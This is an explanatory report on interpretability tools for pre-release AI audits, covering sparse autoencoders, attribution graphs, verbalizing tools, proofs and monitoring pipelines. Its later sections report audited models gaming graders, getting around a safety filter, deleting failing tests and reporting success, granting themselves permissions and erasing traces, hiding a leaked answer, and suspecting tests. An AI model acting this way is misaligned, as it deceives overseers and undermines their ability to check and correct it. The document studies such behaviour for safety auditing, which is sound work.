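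An NLA may have omitted a model's suspicion that it was being tested. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.6 had the chance to blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a grader look for the same suspicion in NLA explanations of 50 random tokens from each transcript. The suspicion appeared in the explanations less often than in the model's own words, apparently because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But it was also missing from the explanations for tokens right beside the written suspicion. The explanations alone aren't enough to tell whether the NLA left it out or those activations did not contain it.

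### Putting the summary back into the model

A stricter test is to replace an activation with its reconstruction, let the model finish its computation, and measure how much worse it predicts text. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, did this with GPT-4, a leading model at the time, and an SAE with 16 million features. On the measure that earlier researchers had used, the SAE did extremely well:

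loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

"Loss with zeros" is the model's prediction loss when the whole activation is set to zero. The SAE scored 98.2%, but zeroing an activation does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. For example, if the original loss is 2 and zeros raise it to 12, an SAE that raises it to 2.18 scores 98.2%, even though lowering a model's loss by 0.18 may take a great deal of computing power. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated how much training compute an ordinary model would have needed to predict text as well as GPT-4 did with the SAE in place. The answer was only 10% of GPT-4's.

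They also found that larger models needed larger SAEs to reach the same error, so the problem probably gets worse as models grow.

Prediction loss is still only a proxy for what an auditor wants. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues for judging SAEs by whether they measurably improve performance on useful tasks. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested SAEs on a safety task, detecting users who want to cause harm. They added jailbreaks to some harmful prompts and made some harmless ones look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a dangerous request contained. They held back some techniques of both kinds for a final test on unfamiliar prompts.

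Given a random harmful prompt and a random harmless one, an ordinary probe on the raw activations scored the harmful one higher about 99.9% of the time, even on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single SAE feature could not properly separate harmful from harmless prompts even in the training examples. A probe that combined about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones.

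To find out whether the SAE had lost the information or only scattered it over many features, Smith and colleagues trained a probe on the SAE's whole reconstruction. On familiar prompts, this probe was only about 0.2 percentage points worse than the one trained on raw activations, but on unfamiliar prompts it was 4.8 points worse, which means it misranked about one more pair in 20. The reconstruction had therefore lost some information, and a test on familiar prompts alone would hardly have revealed the loss. Training the SAE further on chat conversations reduced the gap on unfamiliar prompts to 3.9 points.

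Other teams have had similarly disappointing results. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) write in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that a growing number of negative results casts doubt on whether SAEs recover meaningful features.

The SAE detected harm less well than an ordinary probe in the Google DeepMind comparison, but the comparison was a little unfair to the SAE because the researchers had used it to clean their data. In an early version of the data, one of the SAE features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the researchers found that only the harmless prompts contained questions. An ordinary probe could have learned the same shortcut, and nobody would have noticed it in the probe's list of numbers.

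### Errors that build up between layers

Swapping in one reconstruction directly changes only one layer, but the replacement models behind attribution graphs replace every MLP, so errors in earlier layers carry into later ones. If each of 17 transcoder layers had a 4% chance of spoiling the answer, the replacement would match the original's answer only about half the time, since 0.96¹⁷ is about 0.5. Ameisen and colleagues found about that much agreement for their 18-layer model, though they tested it on fairly hard text, leaving out every token that the original predicted wrongly or with more than 80% confidence.

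Some later replacement models match their originals more often. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports agreement on 98.7% of tokens for a model with 0.6 billion weights. But its prompts came from a narrow set of tasks, so this figure is not comparable with the earlier one. A replacement that works on those prompts may also fail on others.

Adding back the transcoders' errors on a single prompt corrects the answer, but the attribution graph shows them as error nodes with no label or cause. Two scores measure how much the graph depends on these nodes. Completeness is the share of the graph's inputs, weighted by importance, that come from features or tokens. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the answer that researchers can trace all the way back to the prompt.

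Suppose an answer depends on a chain of three steps, and each step gets 80% of its input from the step before and 20% from an error node. Completeness is 0.8, but only about 51% (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of the influence on the answer traces back to the prompt.

For one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report similar completeness with a cross-layer transcoder (0.80) and with a separate transcoder for each layer (0.78), but the replacement scores were 0.61 and 0.37. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers edited a fact in a model and then traced prompts about it with the old transcoder. The typical replacement score fell by about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. An auditor who reports only completeness may therefore make a poor graph look good.

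Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, misspelled and in random capitals, for a macro that searches for passwords, and the model refused. They could not trace the refusal to its source because nearly every node for the scrambled words was an error node. Attackers scramble prompts like this on purpose, so a tool trained on ordinary text may be least informative about the inputs that worry auditors most.

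Adding back the errors also doesn't make the replacement model respond to changes as the original model would. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change to both, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers.

### False claims in fluent English

An attribution graph at least marks the places where it fails. An NLA can fill such gaps with plausible sentences.

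Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often this happens by running the NLA for Opus 4.6 on ordinary text. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to pick out and check each explanation's claims about the text, and a substantial share were false. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one explanation named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

Claims about themes, such as which dynasty the passage concerned, were true more often than claims about names or quotations. The researchers also ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared for several of those tokens.

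Repetition helps separate true claims from false ones. Suppose a particular false claim has a 10% chance of appearing at each of ten tokens, and a true one has a 50% chance. If the tokens were independent, the false claim would appear at five or more of them only 0.2% of the time, and the true one 62% of the time. But neighbouring activations have a lot in common, so the same mistake can recur and the real difference is probably smaller.

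The researchers also tried using the NLA's reconstructor to check whether the claims in an explanation were true. They deleted one claim at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the results for individual transcripts were too noisy to rely on. Deleting a false claim on the right subject also worsened it more than deleting an irrelevant one. One would expect this if a claim that names, for example, the wrong king from the right dynasty still helps the reconstructor produce roughly the right activation.

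The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training while the FVE rose, so a higher FVE does not mean a more truthful NLA. These checks also do not cover the claims auditors care about most, which are about what the model intended. A claim about a passage can be compared with the passage, but there is nothing similar to check claims about intent against.

### Accurate features with misleading labels

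A tool can find a real feature and still give it a bad label. Ameisen and colleagues made this mistake even in arithmetic, where they could check a feature on every possible sum. From examples of text, they took one feature to mean that a sum ended in 5, but it responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. The label was too broad, because other sums also end in 5, such as 2 + 3. The researchers suggest that labels must be much worse for something like refusal, which is nuanced and has no complete list of cases to check.

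Automatic scoring can reward labels that are too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a feature that responded to "stop" at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". A label that covered every use of "stop" scored well because it included all the right cases, even though it also included many wrong ones.

An average score for a whole SAE can also be misleading. Suppose an SAE has 9,900 features with clear labels, each active on one token in 100,000, and 100 unreadable features that are always active. Then 99% of its features are readable, but on a typical token nearly all the active features are unreadable. Smith and colleagues give a similar example and recommend weighting each feature's score by how often the feature is active.

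The most serious mistakes for a safety audit are about what a feature makes the model do. For example, strengthening the "unsafe and risky code" feature in Claude Mythos Preview made the model refuse to keep searching for credentials. In some other settings, Anthropic found that moderately strengthening a feature for a forbidden action made the action more common, and only strengthening it further suppressed the action. An auditor who saw that such a feature was strongly active could not tell from its label whether the model was about to do something risky or refuse.

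Emotion labels were no better as a guide. Anthropic studied destructive actions in an early version of the same model, such as deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete. Strengthening directions labelled "peaceful" and "relaxed" made these actions more common, while strengthening those for frustration or paranoia made them rarer, so an auditor who treated anger as a warning sign would have been misled. Anthropic suspects that negative emotions make the model stop and think.

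In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous permission into a script, and the model planned a way around the filter. Features labelled for policy violations and secrecy were active, but a tool that, like an NLA, describes activations in words presented the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic interprets the features as tracking the act of getting around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. The label "violation" implies more guilt than the feature shows.

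Šekrst and Geld raise the same problem for evaluation awareness. When researchers make a test more realistic, the NLA's explanations mention testing less often. This would happen if the NLA were detecting a belief about being tested, but also if it were detecting only a representation of artificial-looking prompts. The difference matters because a model that notices an artificial prompt without concluding that it is being tested isn't putting on good behavior for the testers.

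### What a proof can guarantee

Another way to measure an explanation is by what someone can prove with it. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the models were right 99.92% of the time.

The most direct way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ = 16.8 million possible inputs. This gives the exact figure and requires no understanding of how the model works, but it would be infeasible for a model that reads even a short paragraph. Gross and colleagues therefore worked out how the models did the task. A model gives about 3.4 times as much attention to a number as to the number one below it, then copies whatever it attends to. Using this explanation, they could write proofs by checking far fewer cases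 and assuming the worst about everything else.

| Proof | Arithmetic steps, roughly | Accuracy guaranteed | Inputs the model might still get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% | 13,000 |
| Check combinations of up to three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% | 790,000 |
| Check pairs, using an extra fact about the model | 2 million | 70.2% | 5 million |
| Check pairs, without the extra fact | 2 million | 34.9% | 11 million |

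The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. But the last two take about the same amount of computing, and one guarantees twice as much as the other because it uses more of what the researchers knew about the model.

Knowing how a model works can help prove that it gives the right answer. Suppose two parts of a model determine how far the right answer is ahead of the wrong ones. They contribute +3 and −2 when the first number in the input is large, and −2 and +3 when it is small. The total is always +1, so the model is always right. Taking the worst value of each part separately gives −2 − 2 = −4, which is too low to prove this, but somebody who knows that both parts depend on the same number can add them first and get +1.

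*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats such proofs as a general way to grade explanations of models. More accurate explanations give stronger guarantees, and simpler ones give shorter proofs.

Small unexplained errors are the main obstacle to scaling this up. They may mostly cancel out in practice, but a proof has to cover the case where they combine in the worst possible way, unless somebody can show that this can't happen. Suppose each layer can double any existing error and add 0.1 of its own. The worst-case error is then 0.1 after one layer, 0.3 after two and more than 100 after ten.

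*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to turn a crosscoder into a proof automatically, instead of writing each proof by hand. A crosscoder is similar to an SAE but rebuilds several layers at once from one set of features. The error terms are too large to guarantee anything useful about a whole model, but the method does give meaningful guarantees for single MLP layers.

They also measured how much reconstruction error rises when the account is simplified so that a single feature supplies more of each neuron's input. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature supplied about 30% of the input to a typical neuron. An extra training penalty raised this to 60% with almost no increase in error, and to 80% with an increase of about 20%. Current tools may therefore be less readable than they could be at the same fidelity, at least in small models.

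*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers a different kind of guarantee, that a small part of a model agrees with the whole model across a continuous range of inputs. Its experiments used vision models.

A safety audit would also need a precise statement to prove. "Outputs the largest number" is precise, but nobody has an equally precise definition of deception. Even a guarantee of 99.99% average accuracy does not rule out a backdoor that works on a single input.

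### Models built to be readable

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the stakes are high, people should use models simple enough to read directly instead of trying to explain black-box models. She reasoned that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also argued that readable models are often just as accurate when the data is well organised, as in a table of criminal records. Her argument is much harder to apply to chatbots and coding agents, because nobody knows how to write a short set of rules that can do what they do.

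OpenAI has tried to bring language models closer to this ideal. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, so that each part connects to only a few others. The researchers then removed as much of a model as they could without spoiling its performance on a simple task. The part that remained was about 16 times smaller than the part left after doing the same to an ordinary model that predicted text about equally well. When they removed only this small part and kept the rest, performance collapsed, which is good evidence that the model was using it.

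Models lose capability when their internals are made readable. A model whose weights are mostly zero has fewer numbers to work with, so one would expect it to predict text worse than an ordinary model of the same size. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes these models as having only "some language modeling capability". It also reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights make sense individually, far more than in ordinary models, and the zeros need no explanation. The models tested were small, including one trained on code and one on simple stories. A law that allowed only models like these would rule out the models people most want to audit.

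OpenAI's researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that convert activations from one to the other. An auditor might eventually be able to use such a sparse model to read a commercial model without weakening it. But the sparse model would be another replacement model, so the auditor would again have to find out where it differed from the original. If Cammarata is right that people can already understand most neurons in ordinary models, developers may not need to give up capability for readability.

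### How much loss an audit can bear

An auditor who wants to explain a known behaviour can often work with a lossy summary, because they can test the explanation on the original model. Šekrst and Geld describe an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. In the attribution graph, a feature for Texas was active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced this feature with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The new answer came from the original model, so a prediction based on a graph that misrepresented the model would probably have failed.

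Auditors can also use lossy tools to discover problems. A summary that omits a concept at nine tokens out of ten may still reveal it at the tenth. Auditors may miss the concept if a tool omits it everywhere, as an SAE can when it has no feature for it. False claims matter less in this kind of search if they are easy to check. Suppose a tool flags 1,000 passages and five of them show a real problem. An auditor who can check each passage in a minute can find all five in about two working days, but the same search would take about 19 years if each passage needed a week of experiments.

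To rule out a particular problem, an auditor should probe the raw activations, as Google DeepMind's researchers did for harmful intent, rather than rely on a summary that may have dropped the evidence. For problems nobody has thought of, auditors still depend on tools that leave things out. When such a tool finds nothing, the auditor should at least report how much it left unexplained on the prompts that matter, which was nearly everything for the scrambled request that Claude 3.5 Haiku refused.

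## Can analysis keep up as models change?

Researchers developed most auditing tools on transformers and usually have to fit each tool to a specific model. If developers change their models faster than researchers can refit the tools, auditors will always be a model or two behind.

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) warned that interpretability might not keep up with AI systems that search for new designs by themselves. These methods often need manual analysis and suit only particular architectures, or network designs. Neuroscientists have long tried to reverse-engineer the brain and still haven't managed it, so understanding even a moderately complex new design might take "inordinate human effort". In November 2026, Barez and colleagues argued more broadly that capabilities are growing faster than interpretability tools can scale, which widens the gap between what models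 can do and what people can analyse.

The argument combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. The first is that new designs break existing tools. The second is that researchers have to rebuild their tools for every new model, even if the design stays the same. The third is that a model changes so much during training that findings about an early version may not apply to the released one.

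### Which tools survive a change of design

Interpretability research has already had to adapt to one big change in model design. Circuit analysis, which traces how features combine into a computation, began with convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters across them. The general idea carried over to transformers, but researchers needed new methods to trace attention. Barez and colleagues note that these methods do not transfer directly back to convolutional networks.

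Many current language models make a smaller change to the transformer, called a mixture of experts. Several small networks, the experts, replace each MLP, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The residual stream remains, so an auditor can still train a probe or an SAE on it. Finding causes is harder. Suppose an auditor swaps in an activation from another prompt, and the model's preference for an answer falls by 3 points. The new activation might have caused the whole fall directly, or it might have caused 1 point directly and the other 2 by making a later router choose different experts. Barez and colleagues point out that these effects are difficult to distinguish with this method, called activation patching. An auditor could fix the router's choices, much as Ameisen and colleagues fixed attention patterns, but the analysis would then leave those choices unexplained, and a layer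 that picks 8 of 256 experts can do so in about 410 trillion ways.

State-space models such as Mamba are a bigger departure from the transformer. Attention can draw on every earlier token, whereas a state-space model keeps a fixed-size memory that it updates at each token. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) tested contrastive steering vectors, the tuned lens and probes on Mamba and similar models. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, report that all three transferred to Mamba. They also found initial evidence that circuit methods work on a version of Mamba with 370 million weights.

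*The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) opened up more transformer tools by rewriting Mamba's layers as a form of attention. Suppose the memory h starts empty, halves at each step and then adds the new input x. After three tokens:

h₃ = x₃ + 0.5h₂ = x₃ + 0.5x₂ + 0.25x₁

The numbers 1, 0.5 and 0.25 show how much each token contributes, just as attention weights do, so a tool that reads attention weights can read these numbers instead. In Mamba itself, how much the memory keeps depends on the input.

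Other tools needed changes before they worked on Mamba. According to *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), researchers had to modify relevance propagation, the method behind relevance patching, to suit several of Mamba's parts. Until they did, auditors of Mamba models would have lacked one of the few white-box tools that helped in Pando.

Diffusion language models start with masked text and fill in many positions over repeated steps, instead of writing from left to right as ordinary models do. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got SAEs to work on two of these models after deciding whether to collect activations from masked or unmasked positions and how to steer a model that goes over the same text many times. Neither question arises for ordinary models. Steering with SAE features was often more effective than in comparable ordinary models.

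Old measurements may not carry over as well as old tools. When the researchers replaced activations in an early layer with the SAE's reconstruction, one of the diffusion models sometimes predicted text better. A small rise in prediction error normally suggests that the reconstruction is faithful, but a fall means the SAE has changed the computation, even if for the better. Many tools also measure how strongly a model prefers one next token to another, such as "yes" to "no". Barez and colleagues point out that this measure doesn't apply directly to a model that fills in several positions at once.

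In these tests, the tools that read or add directions mostly still worked, while those that trace causes through particular parts needed more work. Researchers did this work fairly quickly. Mamba appeared in December 2023, and they had published the first tests of transformer tools on it by April 2024. But all these models were small, and nobody has had to adapt the tools to a leading commercial model with a completely new design.

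Interpretability methods may not have to adapt to new architectures for some time. The transformer dates from 2017, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, still describes transformers and mixtures of experts as the standard designs for the most capable models. Nine years of stability is reassuring, but less so if AI systems take over the search for better designs, the scenario that worried people in 2020.

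### Reasoning that never becomes text

A new design that let models reason at length without writing anything down would hurt auditors more than one that only broke a few of their tools. Taylor calls written reasoning the most informative signal currently available for monitoring models. Auditors have this signal partly because a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only so many steps in a row before it produces a token. To continue a long chain of reasoning, it has to write something down and read it back.

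A latent-reasoning model feeds its final activation back in as the next input instead of turning it into a token. It can then take several reasoning steps without leaving any text for an auditor to read.

In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) tried to recover such steps with a version of the logit lens. In one problem, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each crossword and 5 on each sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The expected steps are 3 × 10 = 30, 8 × 5 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. They found 30, 40 and 70, in that order, in the model's hidden steps. Across the arithmetic problems, they recovered a complete expected solution for 65–93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and less often for wrong ones.

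An auditor usually doesn't know the expected solution. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also generated candidate steps from the lens's output, changed the numbers in the problem and checked whether the readings changed as they should if the candidates were right. They could verify a line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of incorrect ones. This is a problem for audits, which mostly concern cases where something has gone wrong.

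On logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer when the researchers removed all the hidden steps. An auditor who read meaning into those steps would have been explaining something that rarely affected the answer.

These results may also depend on how the models were trained. They learned from worked solutions, and one method replaced the written steps with hidden ones a few at a time, so it isn't surprising that the hidden steps resemble written ones. The models were also small, with at most about a billion weights, though *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports meaningful, steerable hidden steps in models with up to 8 billion. But *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found little readable reasoning in Huginn, a model that reuses the same layers several times before it answers, and what was readable depended heavily on the layer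 and the method used to read it.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends that, all else being equal, developers prefer designs that need written reasoning until interpretability can give similar insight. The experts Taylor interviewed disagreed about whether latent-reasoning designs will become dominant.

Models can also come to rely less on writing without being designed to. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute estimated that, without written working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. Auditors who wait for a new architecture before worrying about hidden reasoning could therefore be too late.

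### Rebuilding the tools for every model

Even without a new design, Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, complain that current tooling "restarts from scratch every release". An SAE's features belong to the model it was trained on, so a new model needs a new SAE and new labels. Outside researchers often wait for somebody to publish one:

| Open model | Model released | Public SAEs released | Approximate delay | Who trained the SAEs |
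|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 | July 2024 | 1 month | Google DeepMind, its developer |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | January 2025 | 1 month | Goodfire |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months | Google DeepMind, its developer |
| LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model | February 2025 | February 2026 | 12 months | University of Hong Kong and Alibaba |

Developers now replace their models in less time than the longer of these delays. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and had released Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2 by early December. A tool released nine months after Mythos Preview would have come out in January 2027, after all three of those newer versions.

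But the table is poor evidence of how quickly someone could do the work if a release depended on it. Google DeepMind took one month for one of its own models and nine for another, so the time probably depended more on priorities and project size than on technical limits. A developer can also start long before the public has the model, as Anthropic did with its SAE for Mythos Preview.

Computing power is a similar case. Barez and colleagues report that training cross-layer transcoders, the tools behind attribution graphs, can take thousands of GPU-hours for a model with 9 billion weights. They consider the method intractable for the largest models, which is true for most universities. But 1,000 chips can supply 5,000 GPU-hours in five hours, and Anthropic has made an attribution graph for Claude Opus 4.6.

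People's time is harder to obtain. When Anthropic introduced attribution graphs for Claude in March 2025, it estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand one, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take about 20 months of full-time work. Few developers would delay a release that long, and much of the work would have to be redone for the next model.

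Tools that work directly on activations are easier to update for a new model. To refit a probe, an auditor can reuse the same labelled examples and run the new model on them once. Activation oracles and NLAs start as copies of the model under study, so they need retraining but not redesigning. For a developer, then, rebuilding the tools is mostly a matter of planning and money. But outside auditors can't fit any of these tools to a closed model until its developer gives them access to its activations.

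### Borrowing features from older models

Wu and Che try to reuse features instead of starting again with each new model. They trained one dictionary of 65,536 features jointly on four open models, so that each feature had a direction in all four. Adding a fifth model, which had not been used to train the dictionary, required only one new matrix, D.

To find D, they run all five models on the same text. The older models supply a list of feature strengths, z, and D turns this list into an estimate of the new model's activation:

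estimate = D · z

remainder = new model's activation − D · z

The estimate describes what the new model shares with the older ones, using already labelled features. Wu and Che train a small SAE on the remainder, where anything specific to the new model should appear.

The features transferred better to Mistral than to Qwen. For Mistral, the estimate had an FVE of about 0.41, compared with 0.65 when Mistral was one of the models used to build the dictionary. For Qwen, the figures were 0.27 and 0.47. When the researchers put the estimates back into the models, the probability of the correct next token typically fell by about a quarter in Mistral and by about two thirds in Qwen. The Qwen result is too poor for an auditor to treat the borrowed features as an adequate account of the model.

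The remainder was more useful. Wu and Che trained both models to pursue odd goals, such as promoting an invented brand of dessert. They then ranked the features in the remainder by how much more active they were in conversations that showed the planted behaviour than in ordinary ones. A feature for the planted goal ranked first in all six runs. In Mistral, the best relevant feature from an ordinary SAE ranked only 12th.

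This ranking needs examples of the bad behaviour, so it is better evidence that the method can explain a known problem than that it can discover a new one. The method also treats whatever the older models share as normal, so if all four flatter their users, flattery will not stand out in the fifth. All five models were transformers of similar size, so the experiment didn't test whether features would transfer to a new design or a much larger model. A developer with several generations of similar models might do better, since it could use last year's model to find what is new in this year's.

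### Handing the analysis to AI

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* also proposed automating the analysis, which is now the most common reply to the argument. Language models already label SAE features and act as investigators in auditing games. If AI speeds up the development of new models, it could also speed up the study of them.

Anthropic automated part of its analysis of Mythos Preview during training. A system regularly sampled transcripts and measured how active certain SAE features became, including ones for deception and reward hacking. It flagged a transcript if a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. A Claude-based system then grouped the flagged transcripts. Anthropic dropped the groups with mundane explanations, such as the model reading about deception, and people reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

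Nobody could do this by hand. If the system monitored 100 unrelated features, and each flagged 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 63% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Most of the work is therefore in discarding false alarms, and no person ever sees a transcript that is discarded by mistake. A judge model related to the one under investigation might share its blind spots, and would be a poor choice if the worry was that both were hiding something.

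The quality of automated analysis can be hard to judge. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) attributes most of the variation in automated label scores to how researchers set up the pipeline. If a new model's features score better than the old one's, the features may be clearer, or someone may have changed a setting. To compare models fairly, an auditor would have to keep the pipeline fixed and check a sample of labels by hand.

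Automation will probably greatly reduce the hours needed to analyze each model. It helps less with deciding whether to believe the results, and people will have less time for that if new models arrive faster.

### When the model changes during training

Change during training is the strongest part of the argument. Even if a developer kept using the transformer architecture, built all its own tools and automated most of the work, its findings could still be out of date by the time it released the model.

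Anthropic analysed the internals of various early versions of Claude Mythos Preview. It trained the SAE on a snapshot from post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, and used an earlier version to build the tool that describes activations in words. The system card warns that the behaviours in these analyses may not fully represent those of the final model.

Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during post-training. Suppose a feature has a strength of 2 both before and after a round of training. Before training, each unit raises the model's score for a risky action by 3, so the feature adds 6. Afterwards, each unit lowers the score by 1, so the feature subtracts 2. An auditor who monitored only the feature's strength would see no change. Partly for this reason, Anthropic had trouble linking changes in the model's behaviour to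 particular features. In some cases it learned more by searching the training data for key phrases.

Wang and colleagues found that SAE features in diffusion models remained stable through post-training. They tested whether an SAE trained on the original model still described the later one faithfully, which doesn't show that the features still affect the model's behavior in the same way. A direction can go on representing risky code while later layers start to respond to it differently. The result suggests that developers may not always need a new SAE after each stage of training, but they would still need to repeat their steering experiments.

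Checks on an interpretability tool need repeating as the model changes because the tool can stop working without any sign of failure. Barez and colleagues point out that a steering vector that no longer works has no effect, but doesn't produce an error. Suppose an auditor weakens an evaluation-awareness direction in the final model and sees no extra misbehaviour. The model may be behaving well for good reasons, or training may have moved its representation of being tested to a different direction, and the results would look the same in both cases. The auditor can start to tell them apart by checking that the direction still separates known examples in the final version, and that steering along it still changes something it should change.

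Rechecking a probe or a steering vector after a model changes is quick. Rechecking an attribution graph that took a team weeks to interpret is much slower, and developers may keep adjusting a model until shortly before its release. A release condition would therefore have to specify which tests an auditor must repeat on the exact weights to be released. The developer could do the slower analysis earlier, as long as nobody presented it as a finding about the final model.

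Even this assumes there is a final model. Taylor warns that future systems might keep updating their weights between sessions, or store their memories as lists of numbers instead of text. An audit before release would then describe only the model's starting point, and someone would have to keep repeating the tests while the model was in use.

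## What audits before release have found, and whether a clean result can be trusted

Anthropic has probably published more than any other developer about inspecting its models' internals before release, so most of the public evidence concerns Claude models. Its auditors have found problems this way and could fix some of them. But how much such audits should influence a release decision depends mostly on what it means when they find nothing serious.

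### From Russian replies to faulty training data

An early Claude Opus 4.6 answered some English prompts in Russian. In one of these conversations the user had mentioned vodka, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found evidence that the word did not trigger the switch. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne".

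The explanations suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a Russian speaker writing in a second language. The researchers looked at four more conversations, in which the model had switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the explanations mentioned each language. The explanations mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the reply began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages, so the NLA was not just naming foreign languages at random.

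A model might learn to guess a user's "real" language if its training examples rewarded the guess. The researchers suspected that somebody had translated foreign prompts into English for the training data but left the answers in the original language. They later found such examples.

The faulty examples support the investigators' explanation, although retraining the model without them would have tested it more directly. The NLA may not have been necessary. Karvonen and colleagues found that older Claude models could usually guess this cause from a description of the behaviour, and a short program could have listed every English prompt with an answer in another language. But the NLA gave the investigators a reason to check the training data, and developers can correct the faults they found there.

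### What monitoring Mythos Preview turned up

With Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, Anthropic did not wait for somebody to notice odd behaviour. Its automated pipeline flagged training transcripts in which the peak activity of a chosen SAE feature was in the top 1%, and people read the most worrying ones. Anthropic gives three examples:

| What the model did | Labels of the active features |
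|---|---|
| Searched the computer for the criteria for scoring its work, and found them | Strategic manipulation |
| Ran commands through another program when its own tools could not do the task | Security bypass; stealthy investigation |
| Emptied some files because a bug had left it with no tool for deleting them | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing |

Emptying the files produced a valid solution, and someone who read only the transcript would probably consider it a sensible workaround. Anthropic's concern, based on the model's internals, was that rewarding a model in training for doing something it represents as wrong may teach it to ignore restrictions elsewhere. Anthropic sometimes corrected training problems that the pipeline revealed, but it never trained the model directly on the feature readings.

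Other readings concerned concealment. One training task prohibited macros (small programs that automate steps). The model used them anyway and labeled its code as not using them. The NLA's explanations at that label described a trick to mislead whoever checked the work. In another task, the model's changes broke a test, and it deleted the whole file of tests, then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The explanations referred to a grader at about a tenth of the tokens, although the model never mentioned one in writing.

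The SAE showed no feature for awareness of a grader in that case. Anthropic trusts the NLA's explanations here because they mentioned grading at so many tokens, and it suspects the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. Anthropic did not test whether the awareness affected what the model did.

Two more serious cases came from Anthropic's own use of early versions. In one, the model gave itself permissions it should not have had and arranged for the traces to be erased. In the other, it came across the answer to its task in records its instructions had put off limits. It submitted the answer without saying where it came from, and overstated its uncertainty so that the result would not look suspicious. Features for manipulation were active during both cover-ups. Anthropic has not seen this behaviour in the final version.

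A careful reader could have caught the problem with the leaked answer without any internal readings, because the model wrote that its estimate should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The missing traces make a stronger case for inspecting internals, because the model gave an innocent reason for removing them and the readings are the main evidence that it wanted to avoid detection. Internal readings can also count in a model's favour. No worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer, which suggests that it found the answer by accident.

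### How often a model suspects a test

A model that recognises a test may not try anything like this during an audit. Anthropic therefore measured how often Mythos Preview seemed to suspect it was being tested. It excluded conversations that openly mentioned testing. In the rest, it applied the verbalizer, the half of an NLA that writes the explanations, just before each of the model's turns. A grader then looked for explanations such as "This appears to be a simulated AI safety evaluation".

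In the behavioural audits, 7.6% of turns showed awareness, which the model mostly did not state. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and the remaining 83.0% showed no awareness. For comparison, Anthropic took about 2,700 turns from its internal coding work. Seven of them, about 0.3%, showed awareness, and the model did not state it in any of them.

The 7.6% figure understates the problem, because a model needs to suspect a test only once to be on its best behaviour for the rest of the conversation. About 29% of conversations contained at least one sign of unstated awareness. The rates were particularly high in some of the scenarios auditors care about most, such as those in which the model faced shutdown or had a lot of autonomy in high-stakes situations. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in how well the model behaved in these scenarios. It also warns that tense situations in real use might produce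 more false signs of awareness than routine coding does.

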